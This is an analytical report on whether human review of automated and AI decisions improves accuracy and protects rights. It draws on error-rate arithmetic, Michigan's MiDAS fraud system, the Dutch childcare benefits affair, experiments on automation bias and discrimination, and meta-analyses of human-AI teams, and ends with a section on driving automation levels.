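Reviewers also change results that were right. Let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch and correct, and *w* the share of the system's correct results that they wrongly override. After review, the remaining mistakes are the ones the reviewers missed, *e*(1 − *c*), plus the ones they introduced, (1 − *e*)*w*:

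final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review improves accuracy if the mistakes it removes, *ec*, outnumber the mistakes it adds, (1 − *e*)*w*. This happens only when the system's own error rate, *e*, is above *w*/(*c* + *w*).

If reviewers catch half of all mistakes (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly override 3% of correct results (*w* = 0.03), the threshold is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. The table shows how their review affects 1,000 decisions from a system with an error rate above the threshold and 1,000 from a system with an error rate below it.

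| Per 1,000 cases | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes that reviewers correct | 50 | 10 |
| Correct results that reviewers spoil | 27 | 29 |
| Mistakes after review | 77 | 39 |

Human review cuts the weaker system's error rate from 10% to 7.7% but raises the better system's from 2% to 3.9%, although the reviewers are equally skilled. The better system makes so few mistakes that reviewers turn more correct results into errors than they fix.

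The threshold depends heavily on *w*. If reviewers wrongly overrode only 1% of correct results, it would fall to about 2%. They can also wrongly override far more than 3%. In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time, so they must have reversed at least about 15% of its correct predictions. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so reviewers probably do better at other tasks.

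Making the system more accurate can also make its reviewers less useful. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, so *c* tends to fall as *e* does. Suppose developers reduce a system's error rate from 10% to 6%. If reviewers still caught half the mistakes, review would lower the rate slightly, to 5.8%. If they became less watchful and caught only 30%, review would raise it to 7%.

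One remedy is to send people only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system that errs in 2% of cases marks 100 of every 1,000 as uncertain, and that 15 of its 20 mistakes are among them. The error rate in this group is 15%, well above the threshold. The same reviewers correct seven or eight of the 15 mistakes and wrongly change two or three of the 85 correct results. With the five mistakes in the other 900 cases, the total is about 15 per 1,000, compared with 20 without review and 39 when people review everything. Some experimental evidence supports this approach. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that ratings were more accurate when the AI model's confidence determined whether to use its rating or a person's than when the model rated everything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the system narrows the answer to a set of options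 and a person chooses only if more than one is left.

Selective review has two drawbacks for human rights. It does not catch mistakes the system makes with confidence. The 900 unreviewed people also receive a solely automated decision, so if the decision has significant effects, Article 22 applies to them even though the arrangement as a whole is more accurate.

#### When some mistakes matter more than others

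The formula counts every mistake equally, while human rights practice gives more weight to grave ones. Suppose the 1,000 cases with a 2% error rate are accusations of fraud, and reviewers can only confirm or withdraw them. They clear 10 innocent people and let 29 guilty ones go. Total mistakes rise, but the new ones cost the state money, while the ones they removed would have led to innocent people being punished. If wrongly punishing one person is worse than missing three frauds, review lowers the human rights risk even below the threshold.

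In other decisions, human review adds the more harmful kind of error. If software correctly approves disability claims and a suspicious official rejects 3% of them, the official denies money to people who need it. Before adding a reviewer, an office therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes its reviewers tend to make, and how often.

The formula also applies only to decisions with two possible outcomes. An official who can set a benefit at any of several hundred amounts may override one wrong amount with another.

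### Volume and speed

The number of people harmed also depends on how many cases an office decides. Suppose software decides a million cases a year without review and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 mistakes. An office that adds reviewers to the same software might decide only 50,000 cases a year. At the 3.9% error rate worked out above, it would make about 2,000 mistakes, a tenth as many, even though each person whose case it decides would face nearly twice the risk of a mistake.

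This protection comes from the shortage of reviewers. If the office hired twenty times as many reviewers and reviewed all one million cases, it would make about 39,400 mistakes, almost twice as many as the software would make alone.

Making fewer decisions protects people when the decisions would take something away from them. If the software accuses people of fraud or selects travellers for a search, the state leaves the other 950,000 people alone. But delay can hurt people who need a decision in their favour. If the software awards pensions, those 950,000 people are still waiting, perhaps without any income, and the delay may harm far more people than the mistakes would have.

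Automation can also increase total harm while making each decision more accurate, because decisions take less effort and more of them are made. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI tools triple the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then grants three times as many approvals, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Speed matters most when a fault has gone unnoticed. If the two offices above both take three months to find and fix the cause of their mistakes, the automated one will have made 5,000 mistakes and the other about 500. More victims may bring the fault to light sooner, through more complaints and perhaps a newspaper story. But the automated office would have to find the fault in a tenth of the time to make as few mistakes as the other.

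Automated mistakes are easier to trace than human ones because a program applies a bad rule the same way every time. Once someone has found the rule, the office can search its records for everyone affected. When twenty officials each make their own mistakes, there is no shared pattern to search for.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

From October 2013 to August 2015, the state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find and punish unemployment benefit fraud, much of the time with no person deciding the case. The state later re-examined the results. MiDAS followed fixed decision rules, called logic trees, that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had supplied. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a lawsuit over the system brought by people accused of fraud, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it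 as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Council of Europe's definition of AI probably excludes it, since the definition distinguishes AI from software that only executes rules written by people. MiDAS is still a useful test of the argument, because the argument's premises concern what a person adds to an automated decision, whatever kind of program makes it.

The district court described the process. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the post. MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of intentional fraud. It also found fraud if claimants chose certain answers, even if they denied giving false information on purpose, because it could not assess intent.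 It usually issued its findings at night. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which MiDAS demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the amount. If they did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

#### What the state's review found

In August 2017, Michigan reported on its review of 62,784 unemployment fraud findings that the accused had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had opened the case and an investigator had then handled it, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Altogether, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan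 Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate, 93%. That figure came from an earlier review, described in Michigan Public's *State review*, that covered only some of the cases. *Automated Stategraft*, by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, applies it to more than 60,000 findings. Kohl is right about the scale of the injustice, but the state's final count does not support 93% for the whole group.

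In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding discrepancies than fraud, and the penalty resulted from the finding of fraud.

The two groups are not strictly comparable, so the drop from 85% to 44% is weaker evidence that investigators lowered the risk than it seems.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it left out accusations that investigators dropped. If 85% of the accusations in both groups were unfounded at first and investigators dropped no justified ones, they would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent people to lower the unfounded share to 44%. Out of 1,000 accusations, they would have cleared 732 of 850 innocent people, leaving 118 among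 268 findings of fraud. Investigators may have cleared that many, but it is at least as likely that many of their cases were different from the start.

An investigator's involvement could also make little difference. The district court found that staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the computer, and that these trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply. The agency's evidence also conflicted on whether a person had made some of the findings. One of its witnesses testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant named Kristen Mendyk, but the system's log listed them under an automatic process that had moved each case through its final stages within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

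#### The wage-averaging rule

By May 2017, reviewers had examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%), according to an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which explains why investigators left so many mistakes in place.

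Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Averaged over the quarter, this is about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. Every figure in her file is correct, and an investigator who follows the averaging rule will confirm the accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

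The rest of the reversals in the interim count had causes that an attentive investigator could have dealt with:

- In 15%, reviewers contacted the claimant and obtained information that the agency had not had before.
- In 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.
- In 5%, the agency had not overpaid the person at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

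Together these causes account for reversals in only about 13% of the cases examined. Investigators may therefore have been reasonably good at getting the facts right, though the interim count left out the computer-only cases, so it is not evidence that they did better than the machine. They did little to correct a bad rule, because the rule belonged to the agency that employed them.

A reversal in a wage-averaging case did not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Some claimants may have worked during the weeks they claimed. The reversal rates measure the share of findings that lacked sufficient evidence, and the share that were false accusations was probably somewhat lower.

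#### Whether staff could disagree

CSG, a consulting company that advised Michigan on the project, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that examiners make them. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the system, though not to agree with it. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh for claimants. That reluctance had probably let some fraud go unpunished, but it had also protected people who made honest mistakes.

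Some officials did object. In its 2021 opinion in the same case, the district court recounted the testimony of Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit. He said he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that the agency's leadership had not acted on his advice. Other staff later warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015. To notice the fault, these people needed to see many results together rather than take part in deciding a particular case, and correcting it required someone with authority to listen to them.

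#### Hearings on paper

Accused claimants had generous formal rights of appeal. They could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission, and finally go to court. Hearings could expose mistakes quickly. In one case that Government Technology reported, a man named Kester had accurately told the agency that he had quit his job, and its representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in unemployment cases, not just those about fraud.

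Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of all findings, although the state eventually reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Many people did not know that they had anything to appeal, because the notices often went to old addresses or to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, had collected benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS issued a finding of fraud because she had not answered it. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, but the questionnaire contained no warning that a missing answer would count as fraud. Claimants who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according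 to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The appeals court took a more favourable view of the procedure in 2023. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges observed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to be heard before losing any money. They granted the two remaining agency supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful, and they did not decide whether the forms violated the constitution. Procedures that satisfy a court in an individual case may still protect only a small share of the people who need them. The same weakness affects any system that offers a human only on request, as British law now does for most automated decisions.

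#### Two thousand wrong findings a month

According to Kohl, MiDAS handled more fraud cases in its two years than the agency had in either of the two preceding decades, and the state laid off many staff as the computer took over. MiDAS also examined claims from as early as 2007. The automatic decisions ran for 22 months and produced an average of about 2,000 findings a month that the state later reversed, so each month's delay in switching them off added roughly that many people's cases. The agency also had a financial reason not to hurry. Michigan Public reported that the fund receiving penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review.

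Examiners applying the wage-averaging rule would have made the same mistake as the computer, but fewer times a month. Michigan's experience therefore supports the premise that people's slower pace limits the number of mistakes more clearly than the premise that a person will notice and correct the system's mistakes.

In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation, with a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system may not make it. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The word "solely" creates the same problem as in Article 22, because the agency could comply by having a staff member apply the old logic trees by hand. In a 2017 settlement, the agency also agreed to obtain wage records that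 show the week in which a person earned the money (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). That change corrects the rule itself, so it helps claimants whether a person or a computer decides.

For many of the accused, the correction came too late to undo the damage. Some had filed for bankruptcy or lost their homes, according to Kohl. A separate class action ended only in January 2024, when a Michigan court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

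## How well people catch an AI system's errors

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people who review an AI system's output correct more mistakes than they add. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Results vary widely by task, and few experiments check who is harmed by the remaining mistakes.

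### Nominal and effective review

Human review is nominal if it exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. It is effective if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change an outcome, and does so when the outcome is wrong. Some reviews are neither. For example, an official who reverses one result in three at random changes many outcomes. But if the system is right more than half the time, the people affected would be better off if the official approved every result.

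The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. External auditors found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure is reason to suspect that the officers' oversight was ineffective, but an agreement rate alone cannot establish that.

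### Automation bias

Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias, or undue deference to a system, leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose software at a benefits office checks claims for missing documents. An official who overlooks a missing payslip because the software raised no alert makes an omission error. An official who rejects a complete claim because the software marked it incomplete makes a commission error.

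Expertise does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

Explanations can make the problem worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Explaining how the system reached a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing, and it doesn't give the clinician any facts about the patient that the system lacked.

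The evidence on training is mixed. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The EDPS is more hopeful about training in which operators see the system fail, which research has shown can reduce the bias.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a system's advice when it fits one's own stereotypes and disregarding it otherwise. Two experiments tested for this by showing participants a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no automation bias, meaning no general tendency to follow the prediction. But participants were more inclined to follow it when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant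 difference. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

People also favour advice that agrees with their own opinion. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. These officials are therefore least likely to question the system when they have made the same mistake.

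Selective adherence can introduce discrimination even if the software is fair. Suppose a program wrongly accuses 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and reviewers clear 60 of them in one group and 30 in the other. After review, 40 innocent people in the first group and 70 in the second still stand accused. An auditor who looked only at the total would find that reviewers had caught 45% of the mistakes and would miss the difference between the groups.

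### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an online experiment in Italy and Germany to test whether professional reviewers prevent discrimination by an AI system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

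The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants imitated work by adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the imitation loan, each applicant received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30. An investment tripled the money, and the applicant then decided how much to send back to the lender. On average, applicants returned 108 of the 300 units.

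The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% accurate and the fair ones about 85%, though the researchers had no separate test data to confirm this. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

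In one experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

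The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic advice, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Professionals with AI advice earned no more than those without it, though most of those with it would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

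Yet the advice still changed who was chosen:

| Advice | Effect on men and women | Effect on Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The bias against men disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Professionals discriminated against women | Professionals discriminated against Italians |

The professionals often overrode the generic AI's advice, so their review was more than a formality. It still failed to prevent discrimination because they did not direct their overrides at the biased advice, even after a warning. An inspector who treated frequent overrides as a sign of good review would have approved of their review.

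The experiment gives mixed evidence on selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in their analysis, personal preferences affected choices to the same degree whether professionals had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The advice therefore does not seem to have strengthened the professionals' biases, but it did not remove them.

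Only a few euros were at stake, and reviewers saw the applicants as rows in a table. A real recruiter has to work with the person hired and might face a discrimination claim, which could make reviewers more careful. But the 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

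### People and AI together, on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure performance in different units, researchers convert each difference to a common scale, such as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results are spread. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

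Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people with AI do better by *g* = 0.53, they average about 65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beats about 70% of the people working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this average gain in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Only 54 of the experiments, with 171 comparisons, also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). If the stronger of the two scored 70 points on average in the invented test, the combination would score about 66.5.

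The second figure is less certain than the first. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and the estimate shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it applies only indirectly to most credit scores and to the risk scores courts use.

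An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to those uses. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The pattern was the same, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI working alone.

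The 2024 study also found that the result depended on who was better at the task. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one of two experiments with the same design, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the other, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

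Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is consistent with the calculation that human review improves accuracy only while the system's error rate is above a threshold. As AI systems improve, they will probably outperform their reviewers at more tasks. If accuracy were all that mattered, an office with such a system should let it decide alone. Staff advised by the system would still be more accurate than staff working unaided, but less accurate than the system alone.

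People may also help more by doing part of the work themselves than by checking everything the AI does. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled separate sub-tasks. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have been the cause.

#### Why better performance may not protect rights

These performance measures include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and a faster refusal does not help the applicant. Average accuracy can also rise while one group fares worse, as in the invented bail example.

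In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the generic models were both more accurate and more discriminatory than the fair ones. A professional who always followed the generic advice would have scored well on accuracy but treated women unfairly. Such experiments also leave out what happens after a decision, such as whether a rejected applicant learns the reasons or can contest them. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy could still be the only person who listens to the applicant.

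### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws that rely on human reviewers may do more harm than good if the reviewers miss many mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

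He then argues that the policies make matters worse. Legislators who worry about a flawed algorithm may accept it if a human has the final say, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When the system harms someone, a front-line employee with little power takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the system.

Green cites as an example a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges could use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because scores can't improve sentencing unless they change some sentences.

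Green opposes fully automating these government decisions. He proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to include evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. If officials would trust an algorithm only if people overrode it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

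In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They argue that anyone who uses the phrase to reassure the public should have to show what effect the human has.

Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping if it applies to every task. He acknowledges that staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The 2024 meta-analysis found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone. Still, an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers are this capable, which is a good reason to require it to produce the evidence Green asks for.

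The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis but puts more trust in better working conditions and design. It treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and says it cannot make up for a defective system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes oversight as one layer in a larger system for managing risk. This view answers Green's argument where an agency has other safeguards, but his argument still applies to an agency that relies on the reviewer alone.

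The size of the loophole also depends on the law. Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas the AI Act requires oversight on top of its other duties. Green claims that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems, but he relies mainly on argument and examples. Showing how often this happens would require a study of agencies' choices with and without such rules.

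### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to find childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent or wrong. The model gave each application a risk score and treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic machines*, received no information about why an application had scored highly.

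An official reviewed each selected file but learned from the model only that the file was suspicious. The official could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score, and so could not discount it. Officials could still check the documents for irregularities, and a closer search was more likely to find a missing signature or an unproven payment. Families without Dutch citizenship were therefore more likely to face a search that found small mistakes.

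As the authority then applied the rules, a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a minor shortfall. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model caused only part of the harm. The all-or-nothing repayment rule caused much of it, and many families came under suspicion through other fraud investigations. If officials had known why the model selected a file, they could have noticed and reported its use of nationality. But they would still have had to apply the repayment rule, much as staff in Michigan applied the wage-averaging rule behind many of MiDAS's accusations.

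### The conditions of effective review

The EDPS adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, all of which are necessary for oversight to be effective. The table pairs each condition with a case in which it was missing. The Dutch case is the one above, and the EDPS describes the other three.

| Condition | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has a way to intervene and override the system | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, with little training on the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, struggled to override it in two fatal crashes |
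| The reviewer has the information needed to judge the output | Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a file |
| The reviewer is free to use the override | In Polish job centres, some managers discouraged or forbade staff to change the category that software had assigned to a job seeker |
| The reviewer intends to protect the people affected | In Australia's Robodebt scheme, managers put the number of debt notices before their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper check |

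The EDPS says reviewers also need enough time, relevant expertise, training and decent working conditions, and should be able to override the system without fear of the consequences. However, an organisation that bought the system to make faster decisions has little incentive to give reviewers more time.

Gaube and colleagues divide the reviewer's task into smaller steps, which helps locate a failure. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a loan officer may miss an applicant's pay rise because the file does not contain it, because it appears on a page that nobody opens, or because the officer mistakes a monthly figure for an annual one. An on-screen warning would help with the second problem but not the first. To intervene, the reviewer then needs authority, skill and willingness, and the correction must be practical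 in the time available.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, such as one patient's scan. Systemic overseers look at many results together and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Systemic oversight is needed to catch a model that selects too many foreign families, because no single file shows the error. Someone has to compare the files of foreign and Dutch families and have the authority to change the model.

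### Testing whether review works

An organisation can meet many of these conditions on paper, so an auditor also needs to test how reviewers behave.

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it does not show whether the overrides were right. Auditors can learn more by comparing rates between reviewers who handle similar cases. If one official overrides 1% of results and another overrides 20%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes. Splitting the rate by the ethnicity or sex of the people affected can also reveal signs of selective adherence.

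A very short time per case can rule out effective review, but a longer time doesn't prove that the review is effective. If a benefits file takes ten minutes to read and an official approves one every forty seconds, the official is not reading the files. An official who spends fifteen minutes on each file may still be looking for reasons to agree with the software. The time needed also depends on the task. The EDPS points out that checking whether a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

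Planting errors is a direct way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. In airport security, software called Threat Image Projection inserts realistic images of dangerous items into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted the item, which also keeps them alert during long periods without real threats.

A benefits office could do the same with invented claims, as long as it removed them before they led to any payment or penalty. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted mistakes, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The office could also submit the same mistake under names typical of different ethnic groups, and a difference in the results would be evidence that reviewers discriminate. To measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct results, it would also have to plant correct cases or have someone re-examine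 the overrides. Planted errors cannot reveal a bad rule in the manual if testers and reviewers both work from it.

Another test is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. The EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way, which can reduce automation bias. If reviewers record their judgment again after seeing the output, an auditor can count how often the output changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

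Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer solves only part of the problem, because they tend to stick to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including medical diagnosis and predicting rearrest. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their own judgment, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

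Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The table applies their average rates to 100 cases, with the person and the AI disagreeing in 34.

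| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21 cases): correct final answers | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right (13 cases): correct final answers | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total correct in the 34 disputed cases | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The tiebreaker gets more cases right overall but lets through more of the AI's mistakes, about seven in 100 cases compared with three. This happens because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the second person often repeats its error. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again. The tiebreaker also takes more staff, since 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person.

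Whether the gain in accuracy is worth these extra AI mistakes depends on whom they hurt. If the AI's mistakes are mostly false accusations, the tiebreaker could leave more innocent people accused. An office could instead drop every case where the person and the AI disagree, but more guilty people would then escape.

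## Driving, from driver assistance to driverless cars

A driver who supervises a car's software may have two seconds to correct a mistake that can kill someone, while an official who checks benefit claims can reread a file and correct a mistake the next day. Driving is also where companies have gone furthest in removing the person, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The crash records of these taxis allow a rare comparison between a fully autonomous system and the human drivers it replaces.

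### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The grade depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
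|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, though the car may warn or brake for a moment | The driver | The driver is already in control |
| 1 | The car does one of the two and the driver does the other | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 2 | The car does both | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions | The car | The driver, on request |
| 4 | The car, in certain areas or conditions | The car | Nobody; the car must bring itself to a safe stop |
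| 5 | The car, everywhere | The car | Nobody |

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both on sale to the public, are Level 2 systems. The driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

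On the five-step scale from advice to acting alone, a Level 2 car acts while the driver watches, a Level 3 car acts alone until it requests help, and a Level 4 car acts alone. The SAE levels describe only how the driver and the car divide the work, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly. They also leave out short interventions, so an emergency brake that stops the car before the driver reacts counts as Level 0, although nobody approves the braking.

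A car can kill at any level of automation, so the right to life is always at stake. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), a case about a man who nearly died in a road crash, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must have measures to keep the public safe on the roads and must make them work in practice. The best evidence on driverless taxis comes from the United States. It is outside the European Convention but has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects life. At the lower levels, a state protects road users largely by licensing drivers and punishing drunk or reckless ones. At Level 4 there is no driver to license, so the state has to examine the company and its software, and keep examining them once the cars are on the road.

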